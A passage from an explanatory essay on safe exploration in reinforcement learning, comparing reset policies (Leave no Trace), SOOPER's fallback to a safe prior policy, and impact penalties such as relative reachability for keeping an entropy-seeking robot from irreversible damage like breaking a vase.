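| Small grid | threshold of 0.4 instead of 0 | 78% fewer | no increase in steps |
| Robot arm pushing a puck | ordinary training with resets | half as many | slower, same final reward |
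| Running robot near a cliff | ordinary training with resets | about a tenth as many | higher final reward |

One version of the grid had two goals, one of which the agent could not leave after reaching it. Both goals gave the same task reward, but the reset policy kept the agent away from the one-way goal. If that had been the only goal, the agent could not have completed its task. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that the agent can return from at least one of the best states.

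Any strict return condition has this drawback. It rules out making an omelette, even though a later task may require one. It also halves the available entropy, both in our room and in the building with ten vases.

The protection also depends on how the reset reward defines a successful return. In the locomotion experiments, the reward is high when the robot stands upright, so a robot that knocked over a vase but stayed on its feet would still receive a high reward. To protect the vase, the reset reward has to compare the whole room with its starting condition, which again raises the problem of choosing an encoder that represents the vase.

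Eysenbach and colleagues also trained their agents on tasks, not on novelty. A state-entropy reward would send the agent more often to unfamiliar states, where the reset policy's estimates are least reliable. We would therefore expect more hard resets than in the table, unless the pessimistic rule blocked most of the exploration.

### Falling back on a safe policy

The agent may need less foresight if it starts with a policy that is already safe. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, use one that comes from a simulator or from recorded data. It can be slow or clumsy as long as it keeps costs low. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets the agent explore while

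cost so far + γᵗ × pessimistic estimate of the cost to come < d.

The estimate assumes that the agent takes its proposed action and then follows the safe policy. It adds a penalty for every step on which the agent's model of the environment is uncertain. If the total reaches the budget d, the safe policy takes over.

In the vase example without discounting, smashing the vase leads to two steps that each cost 1. This exceeds the budget of 0.4, so SOOPER, which checks each episode as it happens, switches to the safe policy and the vase stays whole. With the same budget, CEM would smash the vase in a fifth of the episodes, because it limits only the average cost across episodes.

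The agent can still try dangerous behaviour inside its learned model. A simulated episode ends when the safe policy would have taken over, and the agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the safe policy would go on to collect. It therefore learns to avoid the takeover when it can safely do better. The agent also receives a bonus for model uncertainty during planning, although the same uncertainty restricts what it does in the real environment.

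Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode, and that the agent's performance approaches the best possible. The proof makes four main assumptions:

- The randomness in the environment is Gaussian noise of a fixed size.
- Small changes in state or action have effects of limited size on the next state, the reward and the cost, and the designer knows the limits.
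- The environment is regular enough to learn from limited data.
- The initial policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start.

The algorithm also needs a model whose uncertainty estimates are accurate. A vase that breaks only above a certain force fits poorly with the assumption that small changes have small effects, because a slightly harder push can break it.

In five simulated tasks, the agents learned their safe policy under altered physics and then continued training with the true physics. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit in all five and did at least as well as any other method that stayed within it. It also worked with camera images of a pole on a cart, and with a safe policy learned from 2 million recorded steps. On a real remote-controlled race car, which had to get past three tyres to reach its goal, SOOPER ended with about twice the initial policy's reward. It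 stayed within the limit throughout training in all five runs.

These are the strongest results here for safety during learning on real hardware, but SOOPER learns a task, and its bonus rewards model uncertainty, not state entropy. Wendl and colleagues also describe earlier methods, closer to reward-free pretraining, that first explore without reward to enlarge the set of policies known to be safe and then learn the task. Wendl and colleagues avoid a separate exploration phase because they consider it wasteful when the task is already known, but in pretraining the task is not yet known.

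The cost function still has to include damage to the vase. Doing nothing is a safe policy for a robot in our room, but it can protect the vase only if the agent has a signal for when to stop. SOOPER also relies on resets between episodes and leaves learning from one uninterrupted run to future work.

### An impact penalty during pretraining

The remaining option is to use the impact measure itself as the cost. CEM needs only a number for each step, and relative reachability provides one. In the four-state room, this number is 0.5 for every step with a broken vase, so a budget of 0.2 would have the same effect as the earlier budget of 0.4. Nobody would have to list the vase, and the same measure would also protect the lamp.

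But the agent has to know which states it could still reach after each action, and it normally learns this by exploring. For example, a robot that has never broken a vase has no data on whether it could mend one. Turner and colleagues' SafeLife agents also had to explore without a penalty first. In reward-free pretraining, the entropy reward gives the agent the most reason to try new things during this early period, when almost everything is new.

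This circularity is a limited problem, because learning that damage is permanent takes much less breakage than maximising entropy does. Suppose the robot must establish with 95 per cent confidence that some way of handling the shards has less than a 1 per cent chance of restoring the vase. It needs 299 failed attempts in a row, but it can make them all on one broken vase. If its encoder represents other vases as similar, it needn't break those.

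A designer could avoid even the first breakage by assuming that every unfamiliar step is irreversible until evidence shows otherwise, but early in training this would forbid nearly everything the entropy reward favours. Starting with beliefs that connect different states, as Moldovan and Abbeel do, would help. A robot that knows that broken glass cups do not mend could treat a glass vase with care the first time it sees one.

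A simulator with resets is another source of data, and state-entropy exploration is well suited to collecting it because a good estimate of reachability requires wide coverage. The designer could let one agent explore freely in the simulator, learn from its data which changes are permanent, and then pretrain a second agent with the resulting penalty. If both agents learned at once, the penalty would change as the estimates improved, so the convergence result for CEM, which assumes fixed costs, would not apply.

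None of the methods above combines a state-entropy objective with an impact penalty. CEM limits costs that someone has specified, while *Leave no Trace* and the method of Moldovan and Abbeel limit irreversible steps but use rewards other than state entropy. Someone may have tried the combination, which would take little more than replacing CEM's cost function with an estimate of lost reachability.
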